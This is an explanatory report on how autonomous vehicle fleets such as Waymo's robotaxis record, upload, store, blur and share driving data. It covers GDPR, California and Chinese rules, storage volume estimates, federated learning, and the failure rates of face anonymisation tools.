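# Who may hold the driving data of autonomous vehicle fleets, and for how long

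## What a driverless fleet records and which laws apply

A driverless fleet is a group of vehicles that a company runs as a passenger or delivery service without a human at the wheel. An automated driving system, made up of hardware and software, drives each vehicle using what cameras and other sensors detect around it. Most people encounter these fleets as robotaxis, which passengers order through an app. Waymo, a sister company of Google, opened its robotaxi service in Phoenix, Arizona, in December 2018. Several cities in the United States and China now have such services, and companies are testing cars in London with the aim of launching there, according to the London Assembly Transport Committee's *Who's driving the future of autonomous transport in London?* (2026).

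The fleet operator, the company that runs the vehicles and often develops their driving software, collects data on both passengers and strangers. Passengers have an account, a contract and some idea of what they agreed to, but the cameras also film people on the pavement, who have none of these. How long the company may keep either kind of record, and who else may have it, depends on what the vehicle recorded and which country's law applies.

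### What one ride produces

The table below lists the data Waymo collects for a single ride, based on its privacy policy, last updated on 25 August 2026. The policy has no separate heading for driving software records, but the table includes a row for them because engineers could hardly test or repair an automated driving system without them.

| Data | When the company collects it | What it can reveal |
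|---|---|---|
| Exterior footage (video of the street) | Waymo gives a use but no start or stop | Faces, number plates, the course of a crash |
| Lidar and radar (ranging by laser and by radio) | No times given | Shape, position and speed of nearby objects |
| Exterior sound | Microphones listen for sirens | Sirens, possibly stray voices |
| Cabin footage (video inside the car) | During trips | Who rode, with whom, and what they did |
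| Cabin audio | During voice calls with support, or when the rider turns the microphones on | Speech |
| Trip record | At each booking and ride | Account, time, route, pickup and drop-off |
| Phone and app data | Whenever the rider uses the app; device location throughout a trip | Device, network address, some movements outside the ride |
| Driving-software log | No separate entry | What the system detected and did |
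| Inferences | Derived from the rest | Frequent destinations, which adverts to show |

Waymo describes its recording inside the cabin more precisely than its recording outside the car. A rider can work out when the cabin camera is recording. For the exterior cameras, the company gives only a purpose, detecting "important things in the world around the vehicle", so a pedestrian cannot tell whether they also record when the car has no passengers. Waymo says the safeguards on its exterior microphones are "designed to limit" the capture of voices, so the microphones may still capture some.

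Waymo's rule on cabin audio has also changed. An older help page, *Cameras inside the car*, says the microphones are off unless someone calls support during the ride. Under the August 2026 policy, a rider can also switch them on, so a notice based on the help page would get this wrong. The same page says the cabin cameras are used to check that cars are clean, find lost items, help in emergencies, enforce the house rules and improve the product. According to Motor1's *How Do They Know?*, support staff can review the video when the company flags a rider for breaking a rule, and can end the trip. The article also reports Waymo's denial that it uses facial recognition to identify passengers. Improving the product is a broad purpose. PYMNTS's *Waymo Denies Plan to Use Robotaxis’ Interior Cameras to Personalize Ads* reports a statement in which the company included training models for safety among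 its uses of the data and promised riders a way to opt out of data collection for machine learning.

A Waymo car has as many as 29 cameras, according to the NPR report *Waymo called the cops on teen riders, raising privacy concerns* (Neuman, 2026). *How Safe Is Your Data in Connected and Autonomous Cars* (Chougule, Chamola and colleagues, 2026) gives typical rates of 30 to 60 frames a second for a camera and 10 to 20 three-dimensional scans a second for lidar, and cites an estimate that a vehicle generates over 300 terabytes a year. How much of that a company keeps is hard to infer from the estimate. Engineers call the combined time-stamped record of cameras, lidar, radar and driving software the sensor log.

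Inferences are the easiest item to overlook because no sensor collects them, and a data rule that covers only recordings does not cover them. A company can work out where someone works, worships or sees a doctor from a few weeks of trip records. Waymo states that it infers frequently visited destinations and uses inferences to personalise the service, including adverts.

### Who has a claim on the data

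A ride in San Mateo, California, in July 2026 shows how quickly the claims conflict. According to the police account Neuman reported, Waymo's systems detected two 15-year-olds who were allegedly drinking and firing toy guns from the car. The company disabled the vehicle and called the police, who had heard that a "firearm" was involved and made a high-risk stop. Officers released the teenagers to their parents and delayed a decision on charges until they had seen the cabin video.

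The operator in such a case wants to protect its cars, settle disputes and fix faults. The security researcher Bruce Schneier, speaking to Neuman, compared cabin cameras to a taxi driver's glance in the mirror and gave the example of a car that comes back with its cushions slashed. That is a fair argument for keeping cabin footage until someone has inspected the car, but it does little to justify keeping it for months. Alessandro Acquisti of MIT told Neuman of an opposing worry, that operators may use a duty to report crime as a pretext for hoarding identifiable data for unspecified future purposes.

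Passengers mostly want the footage deleted once the ride is over, unless they need it to recover a phone left in the car or disprove a false accusation. They may not expect the operator to share their trip data with other people. Waymo may give trip details to an employer who pays for the ride, and live trip locations to a parent whose account it has linked to a teenager's.

Passers-by want to go unrecorded or, failing that, to find out what the company holds. Waymo tells Europeans that its data may include faces and number plates, and its *Exercising your privacy rights* offers UK residents a form for images from the exterior sensors. A crash victim wants the data from the seconds around the impact saved before the system overwrites it. Insurers want the same data to decide who pays, and they also want driving data in general. Chougule and colleagues list insurers, manufacturers and maintenance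 firms among those who already use car data, in many cases without the user's explicit permission.

The vehicle's owner may be yet another party. Uber's *Responsibly collecting roadway data* describes a project in which third parties own and drive ordinary cars fitted with outward-facing cameras, and Uber and its partners use the footage to develop self-driving software. Such an owner has an interest in footage of damage to the car and of any crash that might lead to a claim, but does not decide what happens to the recordings.

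Public authorities also want the data. Safety regulators want evidence of how the automated driving system behaves, and *In use monitoring of AVs Data Privacy*, from the British transport research body TRL, treats monitoring and enforcement as something the data must support, alongside the driving itself. Cities want information about their own streets. Transport for London (TfL) must consent before the government can permit a driverless passenger service there, and the chair of the London Assembly Transport Committee wants TfL's guidance to require clear plans for data sharing. Police want evidence, often about crimes unrelated to the ride. Neuman mentions a Los Angeles hit-and-run inquiry that was helped by video from a passing Waymo. Foreign states may want access to data on servers within their reach, or may want to keep data about their own streets and citizens from a rival. Waymo warns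 Canadian riders that data held outside the country may fall under laws that let foreign governments access it.

### Privacy law and its terms

Three kinds of law apply to these claims. Privacy law limits how long a company may keep data about people, safety law sets the minimum it must keep, and security law restricts where the data may go and who may hold it. Most of the terms come from privacy law.

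The European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) covers companies established in the Union and outside companies that offer services to people there or monitor their behaviour there. A company needs a legal ground, such as consent, a contract or a legitimate interest, to process personal data. The preamble says companies should limit storage to "a strict minimum" and set time limits for erasure or periodic review, but it gives no number of days (Official Journal of the European Union, 2016).

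Britain kept the regulation after leaving the EU and has since amended it. The *United Kingdom General Data Protection Regulation* (2016) retains the central definitions, but since February 2026 it has explicitly included commercial technological development in "scientific research", provided the work can reasonably be called scientific, which is relevant to developers of driving software. Britain also recognises certain legitimate interests, including preventing and detecting crime. Waymo notes that, for these, it need not weigh its own interests against those of the person concerned.

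The California Consumer Privacy Act gives the state's residents the right to see, correct and delete their data and to opt out of its sale, subject to exceptions. The act defines a sale broadly. Waymo says it may "sell" identifiers and online activity data to advertising partners, or "share" them, as the act defines those terms, unless the resident opts out. Much of the act's protection depends on residents making a request, whereas European law requires a company to have a legal basis before it processes personal data.

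The European and British texts both define personal data as any information relating to an identified or identifiable person, and list location data as one means of identifying someone. A trip record with a name on it qualifies, as does an image of a face at a crossing. A number plate also qualifies in practice, because a public register links it to the vehicle's keeper. A route file with the name removed usually qualifies too, because a pickup from the same house every morning effectively identifies the passenger. Whether lidar data qualifies is less clear. Uber states that its lidar and radar data cannot identify individuals. This is plausible for a point cloud alone, but less so when the points share a timestamp with video of the same pedestrian.

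The controller is whoever decides why and how the data is processed, and it has most of the legal duties. For riders in Britain, the controller is Waymo LLC, the American company. In Germany, Waymo names Waymo LLC and its German subsidiary as joint controllers for much of the processing, with the subsidiary alone responsible for creating accounts and taking payment. A cloud host that stores video on the operator's instructions is a processor, which has its own duties but does not decide why the data is processed.

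Pseudonymised data are data stripped of direct identifiers that someone can still link back to a person using additional information. Suppose an operator replaces each rider's name with a random code, keeps the key secret and sends the coded routes to a mapping contractor. The routes might not be personal data in the contractor's hands, after a September 2025 ruling by the Court of Justice of the European Union in *EDPS v SRB*. In that case, an EU banking authority had passed coded comments from shareholders and creditors of a failed bank to the consultancy Deloitte. The court held that pseudonymised data need not be personal data for every holder, because the coding may in practice prevent a recipient from identifying anyone. It also held that the duty to tell people about the transfer depends on whether the controller could identify them when it collected the data. By that reasoning, the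 operator must still tell its riders about the contractor, even if the contractor cannot identify them. The case arose under the data protection regulation for EU institutions, which defines personal data in the same way as the GDPR.

The legal definition of personal data may change. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed revising it to address pseudonymised data, but a leaked draft from the member states, dated 20 February 2026, removed that revision, according to the IAPP, an association of privacy professionals. Anyone relying on the definition should check the proposal's current status.

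The GDPR does not cover anonymised data, because nobody can reasonably tie them to a person given the cost, time and technology needed to do so. A count of pickups per district per hour will normally count as anonymised, but may not if it shows a single pickup in a rural district at three in the morning.

### Where safety and security law conflict with it

A retention period is how long a company keeps a kind of data before deleting it. Privacy law shortens this period, while safety law lengthens it for at least some of the data. According to *Driverless Vehicles on British Roads* (Jones Day, 2026), the British government's guidance of 31 March 2026 attaches safety, operational and reporting requirements to permission for pilots without a safety driver. A company cannot report on data it has erased, so a reporting requirement also obliges it to keep the relevant data, even where the rule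 states no period. Crash recorders, which save the data from around a collision, serve the same purpose.

Security laws can restrict where data is stored or who can access it. China requires companies to store certain vehicle data inside the country, and the United States restricts sales of bulk location data to buyers tied to particular foreign states. Such rules can make an operator's plans impossible even if they don't limit how long it keeps data. Uber keeps its European street footage on servers in Europe but may let people in the United States view it, which would satisfy a rule about where data is stored but could violate one about who can view it.

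If a robotaxi brakes hard beside a cyclist, who then falls, its exterior cameras may record both the cyclist and twenty people waiting to cross. Under privacy law, the company needs a reason to keep footage of those twenty people's faces. A safety investigator will want the whole scene, since one of them may have stepped into the road. If the country restricts exports of street video, the engineers best able to explain the braking may work abroad, where they cannot lawfully open the file.

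The conflict between privacy and safety can be partly resolved because the GDPR allows companies to process personal data to meet a legal obligation. If a safety rule requires a company to keep a clip, the company may keep it for that purpose and for as long as the rule requires. The rule does not cover the rest of the day's footage.

Under the GDPR's preamble, a legal obligation to keep data must have a basis in EU or member state law. If an American court orders a company to preserve footage from Hamburg, the company has a legal hold (an order or duty that suspends deletion because the data may be evidence), but it cannot rely on that order as a legal obligation in Germany. It would need another ground, most likely its legitimate interest in defending the claim, and would have to show that the interests of the people in the footage do not outweigh its own.

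A legal hold can also prevent a company from deleting data when a person asks. A San Mateo passenger who asked for deletion of the cabin video while charges were pending would probably be refused if the company was under an order to preserve it. Waymo tells Europeans that a legal requirement to keep information may override their rights.

### Robotaxi fleets and privately owned cars

A private car with driver assistance may carry similar sensors and report to its maker, but the legal position differs. A robotaxi operator runs the vehicle, decides what the data is used for, holds the account and receives the sensor log, so there is usually one obvious company to ask about the data. With a private car, the owner, relatives and friends may all drive it, the maker receives data from it, and an insurer may have access too. When the British government consulted on automated lane keeping, the Information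 Commissioner's Office (ICO), Britain's data protection regulator, wrote that it was not clear who would be the controller of personal data in the system that stores records of automated driving (ICO, 2020). The consultation mentioned both manufacturers and insurers.

Consent also works differently in a robotaxi than in a privately owned car. The ICO's *Connected transport* explains that British electronic privacy rules generally require consent before a company stores or reads information on a user's device, and that a connected car is likely to count as one. The owner can give that consent while setting up the car, but a passenger in the back has not seen the request. In a robotaxi, the equipment belongs to the operator, so the device rule probably matters more for the rider's phone. The operator can show its notice to the person who books, but not to that person's companions.

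In a shared private car, the next driver can read data the previous one left behind, such as a home address in the navigation system. Robotaxi passengers learn little about each other, but one company accumulates a record of every ride. Both kinds of vehicle raise the same privacy problem for people outside them. In its response to the Law Commission's consultation on automated vehicles, the ICO (2021) counted pedestrians among those whose data such vehicles process, along with owners, drivers and passengers. The GDPR exempts what an individual does in a purely personal or household activity, but this exemption does not cover a manufacturer that receives street video from a customer's car, or a fleet operator.

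## Choosing what stays in the vehicle and what goes to a server

A robotaxi uses each camera frame within a fraction of a second. After that, the frame is useful only to someone reviewing the drive, such as an engineer or a crash investigator. The operator must therefore decide what the car should save and how much of that should go to company servers. Deletion dates, police requests and export rules matter mainly for the data kept after these decisions.

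### The path from sensor to server

Wang et al. (2024) describe a typical autonomous vehicle that collects camera and lidar data, along with brake status, wheel speed, steering angle and window position from its internal networks. The car timestamps these streams with a common clock and writes them to a drive, so that an engineer can later match a braking command to the image that caused it.

The drive usually works as a rolling buffer, in which new data overwrite the oldest once the drive is full. A 2-terabyte drive holds 40 hours of driving at 50 gigabytes an hour, but less than three hours at 700 gigabytes an hour. The length of the buffer is in effect the first retention period, and a fleet's data rules should state it in hours.

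A trigger is a preset condition that makes the car copy part of the buffer to a protected area, where new data cannot overwrite it. The saved clip starts some seconds before the trigger, because the cause of a crash comes before the impact. The car therefore has to record continuously, even if it keeps almost none of the data.

Some video leaves the car without going through the buffer. A car that cannot work out a situation may open a live video link to a remote assistant, a person who advises it from a distance. If the company's server records that session, the company still has a copy after the car's drive is overwritten.

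Most other data wait until the car returns to its depot. A car that produces 800 gigabytes a day would need about 36 hours to send them over a mobile connection of 50 megabits a second, but only 11 minutes over a 10-gigabit cable. Operators therefore have good reason to send only urgent clips by mobile network. The carmaker Rivian's test fleet drives across the United States and produces terabytes a day, according to AWS's *How Rivian transformed its Autonomy data ingestion with Amazon Web Services*. Rivian moves the data to Amazon's cloud through a transfer terminal, a site where customers connect their storage drives to a fast line.

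The data finally goes to a central store. Zoox, Amazon's robotaxi company, keeps sensor and simulation data in a shared file system and uses it to train its driving software, according to Blocks and Files' *Quobyte storage powers Zoox robotaxi training*. The number of copies grows at this stage because engineers make labelled versions, training sets and test collections from the same original clip.

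### What triggers an upload

The simplest trigger for saving a clip is a collision. An accelerometer, which can take hundreds of readings a second, registers the jolt, and the car saves the clip. Hard braking and sharp swerves also trigger a save, but at a lower threshold. The threshold is hard to choose because setting it too low fills the drive with clips of potholes, while setting it too high means the car misses a slow collision with a pedestrian, which barely changes the speed of a two-tonne vehicle.

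A vehicle can also upload data when its driving software is uncertain. For example, the camera software may rate an object as 55% likely to be a person and 45% likely to be a post, or lidar may detect something that the cameras do not. A related method is silent testing, which *AUTOPSY* (Pape, Bkakria and colleagues, 2025) describes as running a system in customers' cars on public roads without letting it control the vehicle. An operator can run a new version this way and upload data only from the moments when it would have acted differently from the version driving the car.

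Engineers can also request particular scenes from the fleet, such as horses on the road or temporary traffic lights at night. Software in each car compares sensor data with the description and saves the matches. *Dataset Safety in Autonomous Driving* (2025) treats choosing what to collect as an optimisation problem, with the goal of covering every required driving condition in as few kilometres as possible.

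Engineers' requests for clips need more supervision than the other triggers, because no event on the road prompts them and they can cover almost anything. A request for clips of wheelchair users at crossings has an obvious safety purpose, but it also builds a collection of images of disabled people. A fleet's rules could require each request to have a written purpose, an end date and a cap on the number of clips.

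### How much a fleet stores

A simple formula gives the volume on the servers once deletion has caught up with collection:

**stored volume = vehicles × hours per day × data per hour × share uploaded × days kept**

*Can the Cloud Drive?* (2026) assumes that a robotaxi is active 65% of the time, or 15.6 hours a day. At that rate, the 300 terabytes a year per vehicle that Chougule and colleagues cite comes to about 53 gigabytes per active hour. A fleet of 1,000 vehicles that uploads 1% of its data and keeps it for 30 days then stores 1,000 × 15.6 × 0.0527 × 0.01 × 30, or about 247 terabytes. If it uploads 20%, it stores about 4,930 terabytes.

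The data rate is the weak point, because the annual estimate doesn't specify the number of driving hours. If the estimate is for a private car, which *Can the Cloud Drive?* assumes is in use 5% of the time, the hourly rate is 13 times higher. *Autonomous and ADAS test cars produce over 11 TB of data*, an older article from the storage software company Tuxera, gives a range of 1.4 to 19 terabytes an hour for sensors on autonomous vehicles. The table applies three rates to the same fleet, with data stored for 30 days.

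| Assumed data rate | Data per vehicle-hour | 1% uploaded | 20% uploaded |
|---|---|---|---|
| 300 TB a year over a robotaxi's hours | 53 GB | 0.25 PB | 4.9 PB |
| 300 TB a year over a private car's hours | 685 GB | 3.2 PB | 64 PB |
| Low end of Tuxera's range | 1.4 TB | 6.6 PB | 131 PB |

Anyone judging an operator's plans should therefore ask for its measured rate, but the share uploaded and the number of days kept matter just as much. At the lowest rate, keeping 1% of the data for a year takes 3 petabytes of storage, which is less than keeping 20% for a month would take. Training copies and legal holds add to these totals.

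Volume is also a poor measure of what the footage reveals. The fleet in this example drives 15,600 hours a day, so even 1% is 156 hours of street recording a day. If the triggers select for pedestrians, those hours will show far more faces than a random sample of the same length.

### European and Chinese rules that favour the vehicle

The European Data Protection Board (EDPB), which brings together the EU's national data protection authorities, recommends processing data inside the car wherever possible. Its *Guidelines 01/2020 on processing personal data in the context of connected vehicles* (2021) say this keeps users in control of their data, gives attackers fewer openings and lets the car respond faster. The guidelines are the Board's reading of the law and do not bind companies directly, but the GDPR's duties to minimise data and to design for privacy do. The Board has not changed its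 position since, and its summary *Connected vehicles & mobility data* (June 2026) tells designers to ask whether "the car can calculate the result locally" before they export anything.

When the data cannot be processed entirely in the car, the Board suggests a hybrid approach. For insurance priced by driving style, for example, the car or a telematics provider turns the braking and mileage data into a score, and the insurer receives only the score. If personal data must leave the car, the company should consider anonymising it first. The Board also expects processing outside the vehicle to be high-risk in many cases, in which case the company would have to carry out a data protection impact assessment.

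The Board's advice on stolen cars works much like an upload trigger. A tracking service may not collect a car's location continuously just in case it is stolen, and may transmit the location only once someone has reported the theft. By the same reasoning, an operator that wants crash footage has grounds to upload clips of crashes, but little basis for uploading every trip because one might end in a crash.

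The guidelines only partly fit robotaxis because they focus on private use of vehicles and set aside the special problems of shared transport, though the Board expects many of its principles to apply there too. They also exclude the filming of public places, where national laws differ, so they do not settle what an operator may do with exterior footage. The argument about control is also weaker for robotaxis, because the operator still controls footage that never leaves the car's drive. Local processing therefore protects people mainly by limiting the number of copies and the number of staff who can see them. The operator also has to wipe the drives of retired cars, since the Board warns that data can leak when someone sells parts of a vehicle.

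China's written rules are similar. Five government bodies issued provisions on automotive data in August 2021, which took effect that October and remain valid, according to China Justice Observer's *Provisions on the Administration of Automotive Data Security (for Trial Implementation)* (2021). Under these provisions, companies should process data inside the vehicle unless there is a real need to send it out, and leave collection off by default unless the driver chooses otherwise. They should also match camera and radar resolution to what the function requires and anonymise data as far as possible. SESEC's *China Issues Guidelines (2026 Edition) to Regulate Cross-Border Automotive Data Transfers* (2026) describes newer guidelines, but these deal with exports.

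The Chinese principles are recommendations too. Schaub, Zhao and Fu (2021), of the law firm King & Wood Mallesons, call them "advocative" and not legally binding, but advise companies to follow them as far as practical because regulators tend to use such principles when they demand corrections. The provisions cover mobility companies as well as carmakers. The principle that collection is off by default assumes a driver who can change the setting, and a robotaxi has none. If the operator is allowed to act as the driver and turn collection on for every trip, the principle gives passengers little protection.

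Voluntary tests help put the principles into practice. From November 2023, an industry association and the national computer emergency response centre checked cars for in-car processing, no default collection of cabin data, anonymised exterior faces and clear notices. By April 2024, 76 models had passed, including some from BYD and Tesla, according to China's State Council. MLex (2025) reported in August that 49 models from 13 carmakers had met five criteria, while inspectors faulted others for low rates of face anonymisation and for consent settings with no time limit. Carz (2025) covered a further round that December. These tests assess car models, so a pass reveals little about what a robotaxi company keeps on its servers.

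Software can enforce a rule that data stay in the car. Pape and colleagues designed a "privacy manager", a program that controls what other applications in the car receive. It can give an application the raw data, a blurred or noisy version, or only the result of a calculation. A mapping team could learn that a lane was closed without receiving the video. The design also encrypts data so that only recipients with approved attributes can open them. An operator could use this to let crash investigators, but not the advertising team, open a crash clip.

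### What Waymo, Tesla and Uber disclose

Waymo tells Europeans that it stores information from vehicle cameras and microphones to map local roads and to test and improve its vehicles. Its privacy policy does not specify what share of footage it uploads, which events trigger an upload or how many days it keeps a clip. The company says it considers factors such as legal duties and possible disputes when deciding how long to keep personal data, and promises to keep it no longer than reasonably necessary.

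Tesla makes a stronger claim. WhichCar's older report, *Tesla details data privacy policy*, says the company stores and processes most data locally and reviews only anonymised data from its vehicles. That statement concerned customers' cars and may not apply to a robotaxi fleet. Storing "most" data locally could also still involve large uploads. A company that kept 80% of the data in its cars would match the right-hand column of the table.

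Uber openly states that its street-filming project collects footage to share with partner companies, which receive the recordings with faces unblurred. It does not say whether the camera cars upload everything or only selected scenes, and it publishes no figure for the volume of footage. Both Uber and its partners keep recordings for as long as their purposes require, with no fixed limit. A deletion rule for this project therefore has to cover the partners' servers as well as Uber's.

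### Sending model updates instead of footage

Federated learning offers a way to train software without collecting the footage. The server sends the current model to a group of vehicles. Each vehicle trains it on its own recordings and returns the changed model weights, the numbers that determine how the model behaves. The server then averages the results, giving more weight to vehicles with more examples:

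**new weights = Σ (nₖ / n) × wₖ**

Here wₖ stands for the weights from vehicle k, nₖ for the number of training examples on that vehicle, and n for the total across all vehicles. The server repeats the round until the model stops improving.

How much data an operator saves by sending model updates depends on how much it would otherwise upload. A model with 100 million weights, at four bytes each, produces a 400-megabyte update, about one two-thousandth of the 822 gigabytes a car generates in a day on the lowest estimate above. But an operator that uploads only 1% of its footage sends about 8.2 gigabytes per car per day, and ten rounds of training would use about half that.

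Updates can also reveal what the car recorded. Suppose one layer of a model multiplies its input x by weights W and adds a bias b. When the model trains on a single example, the correction to each row of weights equals an error term times x, and the correction to the matching bias equals the error term alone. Anyone who sees both corrections can divide the first by the second and recover x exactly, even if x is an image. Training on many examples at once mixes them, which makes recovery harder but not always impossible. If someone can reasonably recover a face from an update, the update should count as personal data.

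Pape and colleagues acknowledge that federated learning is open to privacy attacks. In their work on insurance, where the model classifies driving behaviour, they combine it with two defences. Local differential privacy adds random noise before data leave the car, to obscure individual records. Homomorphic encryption lets a server calculate on data without decrypting them. They write that the combination does not compromise accuracy, but they give no figure, and noise generally reduces accuracy somewhat. Classifying driving behaviour is also a much simpler task than recognising a child between two parked cars.

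For robotaxis, the lack of labels (the right answers a model trains on) may be a bigger obstacle to federated learning than leakage. In a private car, the driver's braking can serve as a label, but a robotaxi has no driver to copy. If its software mistakes a fallen cyclist for a bag, training on that output will reinforce the error. A person usually has to review the scene, so the clip must leave the car. Federated learning can therefore reduce uploads but will probably not replace them.

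### The case for central storage

The best argument for a large central store is that dangerous situations are rare. If a situation occurs once in 100,000 hours of driving, a single robotaxi will encounter it about once in 17 years, while a fleet of 1,000 will encounter it about every six days. Engineers need to pool the data from those encounters. A trigger can save that data if they thought of the situation in advance. Otherwise the cars overwrite it, and when someone later discovers a fault, nobody can check how often it happened before.

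Storing more footage is an expensive remedy, however. The fleet would meet that situation about 57 times a year. A random 1% of the footage, kept for a year, would probably contain none or one of those cases. A random 20% would contain about 11, but would take up 60 petabytes even at the lowest data rate. A new search request sent to the cars would find 11 cases in about ten weeks, with almost no unrelated footage. The cars would drive with a suspected fault while the engineers waited, but the operator can meanwhile restrict the cars or test the software on artificial scenes. *Dataset Safety in Autonomous Driving* describes using such scenes to fill gaps in data on rare events as a growing industry practice. The quality of the scenes depends on the model that generates them.

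Operators also need old scenes to test new software, which raises a serious objection to in-vehicle processing. A summary such as "pedestrian, 12 metres, moving left" cannot show whether a new version would have seen the pedestrian, because the software needs the original images and lidar points. This justifies keeping a library of difficult scenes in full, along with enough ordinary ones to check that an update has not made normal driving worse. Operators do not need to keep everything the fleet has filmed, and silent testing on live roads can cover much of the rest.

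Crash reconstruction needs even less, usually the moments around the event and the software version in use. But triggers can miss an incident. A cyclist might fall while avoiding the car and complain three days later, after a short buffer has overwritten the recording. Keeping three days of full data would take about 2.5 terabytes per car at the lowest rate in the table and 32 terabytes at the second. An operator could instead keep the full record for one day and a reduced version, with low-resolution video and the braking and steering data, for a week.

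## Blurring faces and plates, and using footage to train driving software

An operator's library of difficult scenes will show many people who never agreed to appear in it. To protect them, operators usually blur faces and number plates before engineers use the footage. This hides most people from a casual viewer, but the blurring software misses some faces, and clothing, place and time can identify a person whose face is blurred. Blurred footage may therefore still be personal data. If it is, the operator needs a legal ground for using it to train driving software.

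### How blurring works and how often it fails

Blurring software searches each frame for faces and plates, scores each candidate and blurs those that score above a set threshold. A lower threshold catches more faces but also blurs more wheels, signs and shop windows by mistake. A low threshold is normally the better choice, because missing a face exposes someone, while a false alarm usually blurs only a few pixels unnecessarily.

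The blur also has to be strong enough to prevent face recognition. In *Training-Free Anonymization of Driving Data with Promptable Segmentation*, Buettner, Azer and Flohr (2026) tested whether face recognition could match blurred faces to the originals. Across two sets of images, it matched 49.8% and 57.0% of faces with a light blur, and 4.0% and 3.3% with their standard blur. They fill plates with solid white so that nobody can recover the characters by combining several frames.

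Even a good detector leaves many faces visible in a large collection:

**faces left visible = faces in the footage × (1 − share protected)**

A tool that detects 99% of faces leaves 10,000 in every million visible. Buettner and colleagues measured rates below 99% when they tested their own tool, FM-Anonymize, and four freely available ones on 300 labelled street images. They counted a face or plate as protected if the mask covered at least 80% of it.

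| Tool | Faces protected | Faces left per million | Plates protected | Plates left per million |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FM-Anonymize | 97.1% | 29,000 | 93.4% | 66,000 |
| deface | 96.6% | 34,000 | Faces only | – |
| UrbanAnonymizer | 93.7% | 63,000 | 73.0% | 270,000 |
| EgoBlur, default setting | 42.7% | 573,000 | 40.7% | 593,000 |
| Autoware anonymizer | 10.6% | 894,000 | 34.9% | 651,000 |

The researchers had tuned FM-Anonymize on their own recordings, which favours it here. On a public set of driving images not used for tuning, it protected 97.8% of faces and 95.5% of plates. For comparison, *Large-Scale Privacy Protection in Google Street View* (Frome et al., 2009) reported that Google's system blurred more than 89% of faces and 94 to 96% of plates.

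These rates depend on what counts as a face. FM-Anonymize deliberately ignores faces smaller than 8 by 8 pixels and heads turned well away from the camera. Such faces account for 70 of its 80 misses on the public images. An operator that quotes an error rate should say which faces the rate excludes.

Missed faces are a bigger problem in video than in still images because each person appears in many frames. At 30 frames a second, a pedestrian who is in view for three seconds appears in 90 frames. If the software missed 1% of faces at random, the chance of at least one frame with the face unblurred would be 1 − 0.99⁹⁰, or about 60%. In practice, misses cluster on faces that are hard to detect, so fewer people are exposed, but some of them may be visible for the whole clip. Software can reduce the number of missed faces by tracking each person from frame to frame and blurring the face where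 detection failed.

Blurring software has no record of the faces it failed to detect, so someone has to mark every face in a random sample of original frames and check whether the software blurred each one. If it blurred all of 299 randomly chosen faces, the operator can be 95% confident that it misses fewer than 1%. Night scenes, rain and faces behind windscreens need separate samples, because the software can perform well on average and still perform badly in any of them.

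Careful blurring is also slow. FM-Anonymize takes about three seconds per frame on one graphics card, so an hour of video from a single camera would take 90 hours. A large fleet would have to process only selected frames, buy a lot of hardware or use a faster tool that may miss more faces and plates.

### Synthetic faces and text descriptions

Software can also replace a face with a synthetic one that keeps the direction of the head, which helps show whether a pedestrian has seen the car. FM-Anonymize has an optional step that estimates the pose of the blurred head and generates a new face to match. Buettner and colleagues ran a model that locates body joints and facial points on the original and altered images. On their own recordings, agreement with the original results was 54.1 out of 100 after blurring and 79.6 with synthetic heads. The loss of privacy was small, since face recognition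 matched 6.2% of the synthetic faces to their originals, compared with 4.0% of the blurred ones.

Other generators may protect people much less. *LDFA* (2023), a study of synthetic faces for self-driving data, found that simple masking reduced the accuracy of models trained on the images by 2.05% on average, while deep-learning methods reduced it by 0.58%. But when Buettner and colleagues rebuilt the LDFA system, face recognition matched 64.9% of the faces in their recordings to the originals. Some of these matches were faces the system had failed to detect, but the rate was still 57.8% among the faces it had replaced. Operators should therefore test synthetic faces against face recognition, even if they look natural.

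*Privacy-Preserving in Connected and Autonomous Vehicles Through Vision to Text Transformation* (Rezaei, Sookhak and Patooghy, 2025) describes a system, designed for roadside cameras, that replaces the whole image with a written description. A model that handles both images and text describes the scene in response to a prompt from a prepared list. A second program, trained by reinforcement learning (trial and error guided by a score), selects prompts that fit the description better, and a retrieval system checks its selections. The cycle runs three times, adding detail.

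The resulting text contained about 77% more distinct words than existing approaches, and about 50% more detail for its length. To test privacy, the researchers reconstructed pictures and compared them with the originals. On one set of face images, the similarity score was 0.85, where 1 means identical, against 0.89 for an earlier face-protection method. The gain is modest, and the reconstructed faces were still quite similar to the originals. The researchers also count the capture of specific people, places and objects as a privacy measure, although such details can identify someone. For example, a colleague might recognise a woman described as leaving a named clinic at 8.10 in a red coat.

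Rezaei and colleagues did not train a driving model on the text descriptions. The descriptions could help engineers search a library of scenes, but like the summaries discussed earlier, they cannot replace the images and lidar points.

### Whether blurring harms driving models

Hukkelås and Lindseth (2023), in *Does Image Anonymization Impact Computer Vision Training?*, measured the effect of blurring by training models on altered street images and testing them on unaltered ones. The models had to find and outline people, vehicles and other objects. The table gives their scores for people, out of 100, on two public collections of driving images.

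| Training images | Cityscapes | BDD100K |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 35.0 | 32.0 |
| Faces blurred | 34.9 | 31.7 |
| Whole bodies blurred | 2.1 | 0.5 |
| Whole bodies replaced with synthetic ones | 20.3 | 12.8 |

Blurring faces made no significant difference, but blurring whole bodies left the models almost unable to find people. Most people in street images are distant or facing away, which helps explain the result for faces. The face detector found a face on only 4,456 of the 17,919 people in the Cityscapes training images, and on 687 of 9,954 in BDD100K. On a general photo collection with more close-ups, blurring faces lowered the score for locating body joints and facial points from 65.2 to 53.5.

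The evidence is not unanimous. *Evaluating the Impact of Data Anonymization on Image Retrieval* (2026) describes an earlier Cityscapes study in which blurring and cropping significantly worsened the recognition of people but barely affected that of vehicles. The 2026 tests by Buettner and colleagues may explain this, because blurring clearly disrupted the reading of heads and poses, though they ran existing models on blurred images and did not train new ones. An operator can probably blur faces in most of its training footage, and use synthetic heads or a small, closely guarded set of originals for software that judges where pedestrians are looking.

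### Recognising someone whose face is covered

In 2014, a Canadian court considered a Google Street View picture of Pia Grillo outside her home in Quebec. Her face was blurred, but the court found that others could identify her from her number plate, her address and the visible part of her upper body, according to *Privacy of Groups in Dense Street Imagery* (Franchi, Sandhaus and colleagues, 2025).

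Software can also recognise people by their clothes, build and walk. In *Generative Video Anonymization*, Chen, Thaqi and colleagues (2026) took 50 video clips and tried to match people at the start of each original clip to people at the end of the anonymised versions. A program that compares whole-body appearance succeeded 95.0% of the time on untouched video and 97.5% after another program had replaced the faces, so changing the face gave no protection against it. When the researchers' own system replaced the whole person, that program's success rate fell to 24.5%, but a program that analyses gait still succeeded 42.6% of the time. People wear the same clothes throughout a clip, which makes matching easier, but the test is a fair model of following a pedestrian from one robotaxi's cameras to the next on the same afternoon.

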